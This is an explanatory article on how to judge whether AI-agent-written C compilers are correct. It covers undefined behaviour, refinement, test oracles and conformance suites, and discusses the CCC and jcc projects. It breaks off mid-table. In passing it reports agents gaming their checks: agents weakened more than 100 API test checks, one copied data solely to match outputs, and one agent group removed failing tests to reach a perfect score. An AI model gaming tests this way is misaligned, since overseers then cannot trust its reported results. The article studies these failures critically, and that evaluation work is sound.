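# Evaluating AI coding agents on systems software: how to judge whether a generated compiler is correct

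## What does it mean for a compiler to be correct?

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into machine instructions that a processor can run. Programmers count compilers as systems software, along with operating-system kernels, assemblers and linkers, because nearly everything else on a computer depends on them. A mistake in a compiler can introduce errors into any program it compiles.

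An AI coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can edit files, run programs and react to the results. Agents have now produced whole compilers and parts of operating systems, often with more code than anyone will review by hand. People therefore have to rely on tests and proofs to judge whether the code is correct, and for that they need a definition of "correct". Requiring a compiler's output to do exactly what the source does is slightly too strict.

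### From source file to running program

Take this small C program:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
#define START 5

int grows(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }

int main(void) {
    printf("%d\n", grows(START));
    return 0;
}
```

The function `grows` returns 1 if x + 1 is larger than x and 0 otherwise, and `main` prints the result for x = 5. The manual for GCC, a free compiler, divides compilation into four stages that always run in this order: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking.

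The preprocessor works on plain text. It replaces the `#include` line with the contents of a file that declares `printf`, the library function for printing, and it replaces the word START with 5. The compiler proper reads the resulting text into a tree, checks that the types fit, and rewrites the tree in one or more intermediate languages, where it tries to make the code faster (optimisation). It then writes out assembly language, a text with roughly one line per machine instruction. For an ordinary PC processor, an optimising compiler can remove the addition and the comparison from `grows` and leave only two instructions. One puts the number 1 where the caller expects the result, and the other returns.

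The assembler encodes those lines as bytes and stores them in an object file. That file contains a call to `printf` but not `printf` itself, so the linker joins it to the C library and some start-up code, fills in the missing addresses and writes the executable. (The `-c` option of GCC skips the linker and leaves the object file for inspection.)

People use the word "compiler" both for the whole chain of preprocessing, compiling, assembling and linking and for the second stage alone, so a claim that a compiler is correct can refer to either. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, uses outside programs for preprocessing, assembling and linking, and the proof does not cover them.

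### What the source program allows

The compiler was allowed to delete the addition from `grows` under C's "as-if" rule. A compiler need not carry out the steps as written, so long as the program's observable behaviour is the same as if it had. Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, its accesses to "volatile" memory (locations that may belong to a hardware device), and whether and how it ends. For `grows(5)`, the program prints 1 with or without the addition.

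Correctness is harder to define when the source program allows more than one behaviour, as C programs often do. In *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft paper for the C standards committee, Svoboda describes the different kinds of freedom. Implementation-defined behaviour is a choice that the compiler's makers must make consistently and document. The size of an `int` is one such choice, and it determines the largest value an `int` can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 on most current machines. Unspecified behaviour is a choice among two or more options that the compiler's makers need not document. Suppose a variable starts at 0, `f()` adds one to it and returns the new value, and `g()` subtracts one and returns the new value. Then `f() + g()` is 1 if `f` runs first and −1 if `g` runs first, and C permits both orders.

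The standard "imposes no requirements" at all on undefined behaviour. Examples include dividing by zero, writing past the end of an array and overflowing a signed integer.

If START in the program above is changed to 2,147,483,647, two correct compilers can produce programs that print different results. One compiler translates `grows` literally, so the processor adds one, the sum wraps round to −2,147,483,648, the comparison fails and the program prints 0. The other compiler makes `grows` always return 1, so the program prints 1. This is also correct because x + 1 > x is true for every x below the maximum, and at the maximum the addition overflows, where the standard imposes no requirements. Even a single compiler can seem inconsistent. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) noted that the GCC, LLVM and Intel compilers of the time evaluated (x+1)>x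 to 1 while also evaluating the maximum integer plus one to the most negative integer.

Whether compiled code is correct depends on the language definition in force. GCC's `-fwrapv` option defines signed overflow as wrapping around. With the option on, 0 is the only correct answer for our program, and the two-instruction version of `grows` becomes a bug.

Undefined behavior lets compilers produce faster code. Svoboda's example is `x = (x * 4) / 4`. If x is an unsigned 32-bit integer with the value 2,000,000,000, the multiplication wraps, as C requires, and the result is 926,258,176, so the compiler has to keep both operations. If x is signed, the compiler may assume that no overflow happens and delete both. This causes trouble for programmers who write `if (x + 1 > x)` to guard against signed overflow, since many compilers remove the check. Those programmers tend to blame the compiler, so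 anyone who judges a compiler by its test failures has to make sure that the tests don't rely on undefined behavior too.

### Correctness as refinement

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives these ideas a compact form. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code, and S ⇓ B for "S can run with observable behaviour B". The strictest notion of correctness would demand the same behaviours on both sides:

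∀B, S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

No practical C compiler meets that. It has to pick one order for `f() + g()`, so the compiled code has fewer behaviours than the source. It may also remove an erroneous operation whose result nobody uses, such as a division by zero, so that a program that could go wrong no longer does. Leroy therefore weakens the condition:

S safe ⇒ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B)

"S safe" means that no possible behaviour of S runs into an undefined operation. The whole formula means that if the source program has no undefined behaviour, then it allows everything the compiled program can do. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. Because the inner arrow points only from compiled code to source, the compiler is free to choose among the behaviours the source allows.

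AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* gives an example of an unsafe program that writes to a third element of a two-element array. All of the following outcomes are allowed. The compiled program may write into unused space and finish normally, or it may overwrite `main`'s return address and continue executing at a nonsensical location. The compiler may also detect that nothing reads the array and remove the write, so that the program always finishes normally.

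Real programs also take input, so whether a program's behaviour is defined can vary from run to run. One that reads an array index from the keyboard is well defined until somebody types an index out of range. Svoboda explains that, according to the committee's study group on undefined behaviour, the compiler's obligations end only when a run reaches the undefined operation, although some people have argued that the mere possibility of reaching it is enough. The current standard, C23, includes a note to the same effect as the study group's view, so a program that prints a line and then overflows an integer must still print the line.

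### How compilers fail

A compiler can crash with an internal error or reject a valid program. In both cases the programmer gets no executable and knows at once that something is wrong, even if the compiler wrongly reports an error in the source code.

It can also accept an invalid program. C has rules whose violation a compiler must report, and a directive, `#error`, that programmers use to stop compilation when, say, a configuration makes no sense. The C99 clause on *Conformance* forbids a compiler to translate a file successfully if it contains an active `#error`. A compiler that carries on regardless hides a mistake that another would have caught. (Undefined behaviour doesn't count as invalid in this sense, because compilers have no duty to detect it.)

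Finally, a compiler can miscompile, which means it accepts a valid program and silently produces one whose behaviour the source does not allow. Yang and colleagues found an example in the version of GCC that shipped with a 2008 release of Ubuntu Linux. A function stores 1 in a signed one-byte variable and 255 in an unsigned one, and returns whether the first is greater than the second. C converts both to `int` before comparing them, so the function must return 0, but the compiled function returned 1 at every optimisation level. Unlike `grows`, this function has no undefined behaviour, so the wrong result is a compiler bug.

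Refinement rules out only miscompilation. A compiler that rejects every program with an error message would satisfy the definition, as Leroy points out, but it would be useless. He treats how much of the language a compiler accepts as a separate question for ordinary testing.

Leroy ranks silent wrong code as "much worse" than a crash. The program compiles without an error and misbehaves only when it runs, perhaps only on rare inputs or years later. The programmer then searches the source for a bug that isn't there. Even if someone has proved that the source program never reads outside its arrays, a miscompilation can introduce such a read into the compiled code. Lattner (2026) adds in *The Claude C Compiler* that one wrong transformation in a compiler can reach countless users.

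Miscompilations are fairly common even in mature compilers, but it is less clear how often they cause harm in practice. The Clang C compiler and the Rust compiler both use LLVM. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) found at least 124 miscompilations that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026, counting only those that could plausibly affect Rust code. But existing programs seldom ran into them. Tan and colleagues built 13 Rust programs with compilers that contained known bugs and again with the fixes applied. Of the 552 combinations of program and bug that built, 447 gave byte-identical results, and the rest had the same code or agreed on every input tried.

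That is reassuring about LLVM, but much less so about a new compiler. The bugs left in LLVM are the ones that years of heavy use had not exposed. A compiler a few weeks old has not had that use, so its bugs may well affect ordinary code.

A compiler's correctness doesn't depend on how fast its code runs, because observable behaviour leaves out running time. CompCert, which has a correctness proof, generates code about 10% slower than GCC's at the first optimisation level. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude's C Compiler (CCC), which AI agents wrote in February 2026, produces less efficient code with every optimisation on than GCC does with none. The definition of correctness also leaves out memory use, even though a program that exhausts its memory does fail in front of its user. C requires a compiler to issue an error message in certain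 cases, but the message doesn't have to be helpful.

### Who knows the right answer?

To test a compiler, one gives it a program, runs the result and decides whether the outcome is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines an oracle as a procedure that separates correct behaviour from incorrect, and the oracle problem as the difficulty of getting one. The paper compares real oracles with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer but is available only in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

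An oracle can easily be unsound or incomplete. One that checks only that compiled programs don't crash is unsound, because it accepts the Ubuntu compiler even though that compiler treats 1 as greater than 255. If a tester instead sets 0 as the expected output of `grows` at the maximum integer, the oracle is incomplete, because it fails a correct compiler whose compiled program prints 1. Comparing the generated assembly with a stored copy would be even worse, because a source program has many correct translations.

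A tester can get an oracle by working out the expected output by hand, but this is slow and limits the number of tests. Another approach, called differential testing, is to compile the same program with several compilers and treat any disagreement as a sign of a bug. The tester doesn't need to know the answer in advance, but the program must have only one permitted result. Yang and colleagues counted 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour in the C99 standard that could make correct compilers disagree. Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the compilers share.

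Even a perfect oracle can check only the tests that someone runs. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could predict which ones would come up. Dijkstra therefore concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show their ...".

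Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, one can try them all. Faster hardware has made this more practical. At a billion multiplications a second, testing Dijkstra's circuit completely would take about seven months, and trying all 4.3 billion inputs to `grows` would take seconds. But a complete test of `grows` checks only one translation of one function. A compiler can be given infinitely many C programs, and most of them take inputs of their own.

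A compiler's long clean record is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes a testing tool, LegoFuzz, that found a miscompilation in GCC caused by code in place since at least 2006. The bug had gone undetected for almost two decades, even though people used GCC daily and researchers tested it with many different methods.

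Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish a mechanism's correctness by treating it as a black box, and that one has to look at how it is built. When people write a compiler, they usually understand its parts, and the tests check that understanding. When an agent writes it, perhaps nobody has read the code. The tests also guide the agent as it writes, so Carlini warns that they must be nearly perfect or the agent will solve the wrong problem.

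## How do agents write a compiler, and what tests steer them?

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested every model in the company's Claude 4 series by asking it to write a C compiler. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working one. Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. The next attempt, with Opus 4.6, produced CCC.

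### How the agents built CCC

Carlini asked the agents for an optimising compiler, written from scratch and without dependencies, that would be compatible with GCC, compile the Linux kernel and support several kinds of processor. He specified a few points of the design, such as an intermediate language in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes optimisation easier, and left the agents to work out the rest.

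Sixteen agents worked in parallel for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running Claude as a coding agent. They had no internet access, so they could not download another compiler's source, though the model had probably seen plenty of compiler code in training. They read 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler, CCC, has about 100,000 lines of Rust, so the agents wrote about 1,400 tokens per line. A line of code takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so nearly all the output must have gone into reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced.

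According to Carlini, CCC builds a Linux 6.9 kernel that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V. It compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg, the machine emulator QEMU and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests".

CCC still relied on GCC for some steps. The agents had only begun to write an assembler and a linker, and both were somewhat buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. On x86, GCC also compiles the 16-bit code that runs at the start of booting. CCC could generate correct code for that stage, but the output was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. On ARM and RISC-V, CCC doesn't need GCC for this step. Carlini adds that CCC fails to build some projects and cannot yet replace an ordinary compiler, and that its Rust code is reasonable but well below expert quality. Carlini tried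 hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking working features.

### The harness, part by part

Carlini put most of his own effort into the harness, the programs that start the model, give it work and test the results. Nearly every part of it addresses a way that unattended agents fail.

Claude Code is designed to work with a person at hand, so on a long task it finishes a part and then stops to ask a question or report progress. Carlini therefore put it inside an endless loop, a few lines of shell script that start a new session with the same instructions whenever the last one ends. The instructions are to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work, choose the next piece and continue until the compiler is perfect. One agent ended its loop by accidentally killing every shell process on its machine.

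Each session started in a fresh container, an isolated environment, with no memory of earlier sessions. If the agents ran round the clock, sessions lasted less than three hours on average. Carlini had the agents keep detailed README and progress files in the code repository for the next session to read.

Sixteen agents with the same instructions tend to choose the same next problem, so each agent claims a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. The agents share their work through git, the standard version-control system, which rejects an upload from anyone who lacks the latest changes. If two agents claim a task at once, the slower one has to download the other's claim and pick something else. When an agent finishes, it merges its work with everyone else's, uploads the result and deletes its claim file. Carlini gave the agents no other way to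 communicate and put none of them in charge.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a test run can print thousands of useless lines, so CCC's harness prints a few lines and saves the details in a log file. Each failure in the log has the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, because agents search logs with `grep`, which prints only matching lines. The harness also totals the passes and failures so that agents don't have to recount them.

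Agents can't tell how much time has passed, and Carlini found that they would spend hours running tests. The harness therefore has a fast mode that runs a random 1% or 10% of the suite. The sample stays the same for each agent but differs between agents.

The fixed sample lets an agent compare one run with the next. Suppose 50 tests out of 1,000 currently fail. A random sample of 100 will contain five of them on average, but three or seven would be common. An agent that drew a new sample each time could not tell a regression from chance variation. With a fixed sample, a test that passed before and fails now points to the latest change.

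The different samples are meant to give the team as a whole wide coverage. If the agents draw their 10% samples independently, one agent misses a given test with probability 0.9, and all 16 miss it with probability

0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185

If 16 agents each draw an independent 10% sample of 1,000 tests, together they run about 815 and miss the other 185. With 1% samples, they run only about 149. Carlini writes that the agents still cover all the files, but a single round of independent draws does not achieve this. Drawing a new 10% sample every session comes close, since only about 6 of the 1,000 tests remain unrun after three rounds. The harness could also divide the tests among the agents without overlap, so that ten agents with 10% each would cover them all.

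Fast mode makes regressions easy to miss. If a change breaks one test, the agent that made it has a 10% chance of seeing the failure in its sample. If the change breaks five, the chance is 41%. This may have contributed to a problem near the end of the project, when agents frequently broke existing functions while adding new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which tests every change automatically, and with stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code. These measures can block a harmful change, but they don't help an agent find a fix that works. Opus 4.6 apparently could not resolve the last few limitations of CCC without breaking something else.

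This works best when there are many separate failures to divide among the agents. Once CCC passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug until Carlini split the task up by having GCC compile most of the files. Carlini also gave some agents jobs that a pass rate doesn't measure, such as merging duplicate code, criticising the design and writing documentation.

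### Why the tests must be nearly perfect

Carlini's warning about imperfect tests concerns the verifier, the part of the harness that checks whether an attempt has succeeded. No one supervised the agents at each step, so in practice their task was to pass the tests, and they had little reason to notice where that differed from writing a correct compiler.

A test that accepts wrong output leaves a bug in place and marks the work as finished, but a test that rejects correct output can do more damage, because an agent may have to make a correct compiler worse to pass it. If a test requires `grows` to return 0 at the maximum integer, the obvious fix is to remove a legal optimisation. An agent in a later session would see the test pass and have no reason to restore the optimisation. An experienced compiler writer would check the standard and correct the test. An agent could do the same only if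 it were allowed to edit the tests, which would also let it change correct ones.

Faulty tests matter more as the compiler improves. Suppose that 10 tests in a suite of 1,000 have the wrong expected result. While the compiler fails 200 tests, the faulty ones make up 5% of the failures, and an agent will rarely pick one. Once the compiler passes every other test, the faulty ones are the only failures left, and all 16 agents will be working on them.

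Tests can also omit a requirement. Carlini asked for a compiler without dependencies, but a test that only boots Linux will pass even if GCC compiles the 16-bit stage, which Carlini calls cheating.

To get better tests, Carlini collected good existing compiler suites and wrote scripts to build and check open-source packages. Carlini also watched for mistakes the agents made and designed new tests to catch them. This last step needed a person who knows what a C compiler should do, so the project was less autonomous than the endless loop might suggest.

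A proof checker is much closer to a perfect verifier than a compiler test suite, which covers only a sample of the programs that people might compile. The checker examines every step of a formal proof, so an agent can't get a false step accepted by trying repeatedly, as long as the theorem is stated correctly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

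### Why a test that guided the writing is weaker evidence

A compiler that handles 99.9% of ordinary programs correctly has about a 90% chance of getting 100 new, independently chosen programs all right, while one that handles 95% correctly has about a 0.6% chance. A perfect score is therefore about 150 times as likely from the better compiler, so it is strong evidence that the compiler tested is the better of the two.

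Now suppose that agents had those 100 programs all along and kept changing each compiler until every program passed. Both compilers get a perfect score, so the score no longer distinguishes them. The compiled programs do work, and the tests are still useful for catching regressions, but the pass rate no longer estimates how well the compiler will do on other programs.

When an agent repairs a compiler until it passes a test, how well that pass predicts correctness on other programs depends on how general the repair was. Fixing the conversion of signed bytes everywhere improves the compiler for programs outside the suite, but fixing only the pattern in the failing test does not. Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed CCC's code and thought several design choices suggested "optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions". This is one expert's judgment, not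 a measurement, but it is a reason to expect CCC to do worse on unfamiliar programs than on its test suites.

Anthropic later measured such a gap in a different kind of software, when Claude agents translated its main API, the interface through which programs reach its models, from Python to Rust. iXBT's *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) reports that in April the new version passed about 98% of the tests but matched the old system on only about a quarter of real requests. While translating the tests, the agents had also weakened more than 100 checks, so they no longer caught errors reliably.

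The weakened checks need not explain the whole gap between the two figures, because a real request depends on many behaviours at once. If a request needs 70 behaviours and each is right 98% of the time, independently, all 70 will be right in only 24% of cases. Either way, the 98% gave a poor idea of how the system would perform in use. Anthropic's engineers stopped relying on the test suite and sent real requests to both versions, comparing the results at each stage. Agents fixed the differences, and engineers reviewed every fix. The engineers rejected one fix in which an agent had copied a missing tool description into the files just to make the outputs match. The new version took over public traffic in September.

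The remedy for a compiler is to test it on programs that the agent did not use while writing it. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark that includes writing a C compiler in Rust, agents see more than 780 tests, and the graders add another suite at the end. Developers can also test more widely afterwards. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) does this with Axon, a compiler whose agent had worked with only a small set of benchmarks.

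### Compilers from later models

By the second half of 2026 a C compiler had become much cheaper to generate. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, had agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash write one in Rust, called jcc, starting from a repository with no code. The run took 123.4 hours, produced 219,676 lines and cost $44.38, about 1/450 of what CCC cost. But the two compilers did not have to meet the same standard. The large real programs in jcc's tests were SQLite and the compression library LZ4, and Huang and colleagues report no attempt to compile a kernel.

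CCC's agents chose their own tasks, while jcc's formed a hierarchy in which managers divided the work by directory and passed the parts down, through up to five levels. Each jcc agent worked on a separate copy of the code, and the agent that had assigned the work checked the result against the tests before accepting or rejecting it. Carlini added strict regression checks late in the CCC project, whereas jcc's design included them from the start.

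The finished jcc passed all 220 programs in c-testsuite, a public collection of C tests, and 32 of 36 LLVM test programs. The other four involve GNU extensions. The agents also ran 100 programs from Csmith, a tool that writes valid C programs at random, and compared the results with Clang's. At first, 61 passed, 4 timed out under both compilers, and jcc failed to compile 29 and miscompiled 6. After repairs, 93 passed and the other 7 timed out under both. A later version of jcc gave the same result.

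All three runs used the same 100 programs, and by the later runs those programs had guided the repairs. The rise from 61 to 93 correct results shows that agents fixed the bugs they found, and the last run shows that the fixes survived further work. The first run is a better guide to how jcc would handle unfamiliar code. In that run, 6 of the 67 programs that compiled and finished in time (9%) gave wrong results. Testing jcc on another hundred programs from Csmith would show how much the repairs had reduced that rate.

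Huang and colleagues also describe a separate version of jcc. Agents using the model GLM 5.2 built it, and two new groups of agents then continued the work. The verifier for this version was badly wrong. In a first log of 1,870 LLVM tests, 275 programs failed when run, and an audit traced 190 of those failures, more than two thirds, to the way the test script handled a marker at the end of the expected output rather than to the compiler.

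The group that used DeepSeek V4 Flash then removed 50 tests in stages and finished with 1,820 passes out of 1,820. The reasons it documented involved test helpers, the target processor, the reference outputs and features that jcc did not support. It is correct to exclude files that were never tests, but excluding tests for unsupported features raises the score without improving the compiler. If all 50 had counted as failures, the score would have been 97.3%. The group that stayed with GLM 5.2 kept a different selection of tests and passed 1,445 of 1,448, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the compilers, as Huang and colleagues point out.

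Other developers used agents to translate an existing compiler into a new language, which makes testing easier because the new compiler's output can be checked against the old one's. TypeScript is JavaScript with types, and its compiler checks the types and produces ordinary JavaScript. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* reports that in October 2026 Theo Browne of Ping Labs published tsc-rs, Claude Opus 5.5's translation of the TypeScript 7 compiler into Rust. It has 1.3 million lines and passes all 181,711 test cases carried over from the original. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's Codex cost more than $420,000 and reached about 84% compatibility. The new translation started from scratch. Antipov (2026), in *$24 047 за две недели*, puts its cost at $24,047 over two weeks and reports a first working version after ten hours.

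Browne never read the code, so confidence in tsc-rs depends heavily on those test cases. Anyone relying on them would want to know whether they check as much as the originals did, given what happened to the tests of Anthropic's API. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), which evaluated three coding agents on 240 projects, gives a more general reason for caution. The agents' test suites beat human ones on average by the usual measures, but largely because the agents wrote more tests rather than stronger ones. The paper concludes that people should treat agents' test suites, especially translated ones, as drafts that need careful review.

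Developers don't have to translate the tests if the tests don't depend on the language of the implementation. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript that includes its own TypeScript translator, moved to Rust in 2026, largely with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Its test suite was in TypeScript, so it could serve as a conformance suite for the new version. The programmer Simon Willison considers this crucial to the project's success. Willison (2026) also quotes a developer who used agents to translate a JavaScript parser and bytecode compiler and required byte-for-byte identical output from the old and new versions. The developer compared the syntax trees as well as the final bytecode, so a parser mistake could show up even if it didn't affect the bytecode. A person directed that work in hundreds of small prompts.

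Requiring identical output is stricter than requiring correctness, and the expected output can change when the original compiler does. In *Introducing tsrs* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare announced that it was helping to develop tsrs, another agent-written TypeScript compiler in Rust, and planned to merge it with tsc-rs. The developers intend to have agents review changes to the original every morning and to run its test suite against the Rust version every night. They acknowledge that some differences remain, such as the order of error messages.

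## What does passing a conformance suite show?

A conformance suite is a fixed collection of test programs with expected results, written to cover as many rules of a language standard as possible. Carlini's main evidence that CCC works, apart from the large programs it compiled, was its pass rate on public compiler test suites. The value of a pass rate depends on what a compiler must do to pass the tests.

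### How a suite is put together

GCC's tests are a good example, although they also cover GCC's extensions to the C standard. The *C Language Testsuites* chapter of GCC's developer manual lists the directories that hold the tests.

Programs in the directory `gcc.c-torture/compile` only have to compile, not link or run, so they reveal crashes and wrongly rejected programs but no miscompilations. A compiler that turned every source file into an empty object file would pass these tests.

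Programs in `gcc.c-torture/execute` must also link, run and finish successfully. They usually check their own results. A test for the Ubuntu compiler's bug, which made 1 greater than 255, could look like this:

```c
#include <stdlib.h>

int greater(signed char x, unsigned char y) { return x > y; }

int main(void) {
    if (greater(1, 255) != 0) abort();
    return 0;
}
```

If the comparison gives the wrong answer, `abort` ends the program with a failure code, and the test script records a failure.

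Other tests contain a deliberate mistake that the compiler has to report. C doesn't allow a program to add a number to a struct (a group of variables under one name), so a test can try it:

```c
struct point { int x, y; } p;
int f(void) { return p + 1; } /* { dg-error "invalid operands" } */
```

The comment gives the error message that the script should expect on that line. Checking the message matters because a compiler can reject a program for the wrong reason. A compiler that never found any header files would reject every program that includes one, and would pass whenever the test required only a rejection. GCC keeps some of its invalid programs in a directory called `noncompile` and tries them at several optimisation levels, since invalid code sometimes crashes the optimiser.

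GCC's *Support for torture testing using multiple options* defines a torture test as one that runs several times with different compiler options. Many miscompilations appear only at certain optimisation levels, so one program can serve as several tests. The C torture tests consist of code fragments that have often broken in the past, so they are good at catching old mistakes in GCC, but a new compiler with a different design may fail on other code.

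GCC's full suite is much larger. David Malcolm of Red Hat wrote in *Testing... Testing... GCC* (2017) that checking a single change meant running roughly 330,000 tests. Some checked whether a debugger could step through the compiled code.

The makers of commercial validation suites write tests for each distinct requirement in the standard. Yang and colleagues describe these suites as aimed mainly at conformance. Some standards bodies also used to offer official validation. *Finding links between gcc source code and the C Standard* (2025), a post by the compiler writer Derek Jones on Shape of Code, describes the Model Implementation C Checker, a compiler that the British Standards Institution validated. Its developers linked every `if` statement in the part that analyses source code either to a line of the 1990 C standard or to a note that it was internal housekeeping. They made about 3,000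 references to 1,300 requirements, so they could see whether the compiler dealt with each requirement at all, which a list of past bugs can't show.

Tests for individual requirements have become quicker to write. In 2024 Jones counted 80 clauses in a draft of the C standard whose violation a compiler must report. They contain more than 300 separate requirements, so an expert who took ten minutes per test would need about 50 hours to cover them. Jones gave 31 of the clauses to ChatGPT 4o, which wrote 242 tests but skipped some requirements. Jones noticed no incorrect tests, and the ones Jones tried on a compiler worked as intended.

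### How many failures does 99% leave?

Carlini reports that CCC passes 99% of the torture tests but doesn't say how many tests there are. GCC's manual doesn't give a total either, and the number changes as developers add tests. A 99% pass rate would mean 10 failures in a suite of 1,000 tests and 3,300 in a suite of 330,000.

Evaluators using torture tests also have to decide whether each program or each run counts as a test. Suppose 1,000 programs each run with five sets of options, and 99% of the 5,000 runs pass. The 50 failures could come from ten programs that fail every time, perhaps because the compiler lacks a feature, or from 50 programs that each fail with one set of options, which would suggest that the optimiser is unreliable.

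A pass rate also gives every failure the same weight, although ten refusals to compile are much less worrying than ten miscompilations. A compiler can even fail some tests and still conform to the C standard. The LLVM project lists torture tests that Clang should skip because they use features Clang doesn't support. More than 20 of them define a function inside another function, which GCC allows but standard C does not. Anyone comparing two pass rates therefore needs to know which tests each tester left out.

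### What the suites missed in CCC

Jones had worked on commercial C compilers and published a book analyzing the C standard sentence by sentence. For Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Jones tested CCC on examples from the book to see how it handled rare features and corner cases.

CCC did well on valid programs. It handled complex numbers, unusual characters written as code numbers, awkward scoping rules, and preprocessor oddities. Lattner had a similar impression from reading the code, and called CCC a "competent textbook implementation".

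CCC did worse on invalid programs. It failed to report many violations that the standard requires a compiler to report, including arithmetic on structs, as in `p + 1` above, and forbidden repeat declarations of a name. According to CCC's documentation, the parser does no type checking, but Jones thought it would be more accurate to say that no part of CCC does any.

Jones blames the training data, because published source code nearly always compiles and so contains few of the errors a compiler must flag. The tests may also have contributed, because the torture programs that must compile or run are valid code, as are the open-source projects Carlini names. A compiler could pass all of them without ever reporting a type error. Adding type checks could even have lowered the score if they were slightly too strict and rejected valid programs.

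Jones also found that CCC contains code for common subexpression elimination, but that it had no effect in a few small tests. This optimisation is supposed to calculate a repeated expression once and reuse the result, so that `a*b + a*b` needs only one multiplication. In those tests, the machine code still repeated the calculation. The program's output is the same either way, so a test that checks only the output can't detect the problem. A tester has to inspect the generated code, and some tests in GCC's torture directory do check whether particular optimisations take place.

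Jones read the code for only a few hours and gave no counts, so the review shows some kinds of failure but not how common they are.

The first public bug report on CCC was about it failing to compile "hello world", the one-line program that beginners write first, on some recent Linux systems. In *Fix #1*, the GitHub user figitaki (2026) traced the problem to a list of directories written into CCC's preprocessor. A program that prints text includes the file `stdio.h`, which in turn includes files such as `stddef.h` that normally come with the compiler. CCC looked for GCC's copies, but its list covered only GCC versions 10 to 14, so it didn't find the files on systems such as Fedora 43, which came with version 15 or later. figitaki proposed a fix on 6 February, the day after Carlini announced the compiler.

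Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, disagreed about whether this was a fault in CCC. One pointed out that CCC worked as long as the headers were where it looked for them. Another replied that a compiler should supply `stddef.h` itself. The second view seems right for CCC in particular, since Carlini had asked for a compiler without dependencies.

The problem did not involve any rule of C, so a larger suite would not necessarily have revealed it. The developers needed to run their existing tests on a machine with a newer GCC or no GCC. Even then, many torture tests would have passed, because they declare the few library functions they use instead of including headers.

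### Why fixed tests miss bugs

A suite can test every feature of a language and still cover few of the ways in which programs combine them. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and almost 4 million sets of four. People who write tests by hand tend to choose the combinations that programmers normally use. Yang and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out:

```c
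int x;
for (x = 0; x < 5; x++) {
    if (x) continue;
    if (x) break;
}
printf("%d", x);
```

When x is 0, neither `if` applies. After that, `continue` always starts the next iteration before the program reaches `break`, so the loop runs to its end and the program prints 5. One version of LLVM wrongly concluded that x would be 1 after the loop. Any C suite will test loops, `continue` and `break`, but few people would write a `break` that can never run, and it took a random program generator to expose the bug.

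Tests can also lose their value as a compiler changes. Malcolm explains that GCC 7 applied 332 optimisation passes one after another. If somebody improves an early pass, it may simplify the code in a test meant for the 200th pass before that code gets there. The program still gives the right result, so a test of its output still passes, but it no longer tests what its author intended. GCC's developers responded by letting test authors write functions directly in the compiler's intermediate languages, so they can test a later pass on its own.

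Another problem with public tests is that a language model writing a compiler may have seen them in training. The torture tests are in GCC's public repository, and LLVM's *GCC C Torture Suite* is a public copy of the programs that must run. This matters mainly when a grader hides the torture tests and treats them as unseen, since agents that are given the tests can read them anyway. Jones searched the web for some of the comments in CCC's code and found no matches. This is some evidence against direct copying of another compiler, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorized any tests.

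For CCC, at least, the tests were a development target, so the 99% is not an independent estimate. Its README, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, says a person wrote test cases "that Claude was told to pass".

### Measuring a suite

Line coverage is the simplest measure of how thorough a suite is. It is the share of the compiler's lines that run at least once while the compiler processes the tests. Branch coverage is stricter because it counts the two outcomes of each condition separately, so an `if` whose condition is always true during testing is only half covered.

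Yang and colleagues measured the coverage of GCC's and Clang's own test suites, then added 10,000 programs from Csmith, their random program generator. They expected these programs to reach parts of the compilers that the suites had missed.

| Tests | Lines | Functions | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC, own C suite | 75.13% | 82.23% | 46.26% |
| GCC, with random programs | 75.58% | 82.41% | 47.11% |
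| Clang, own suite | 74.54% | 72.90% | 59.22% |
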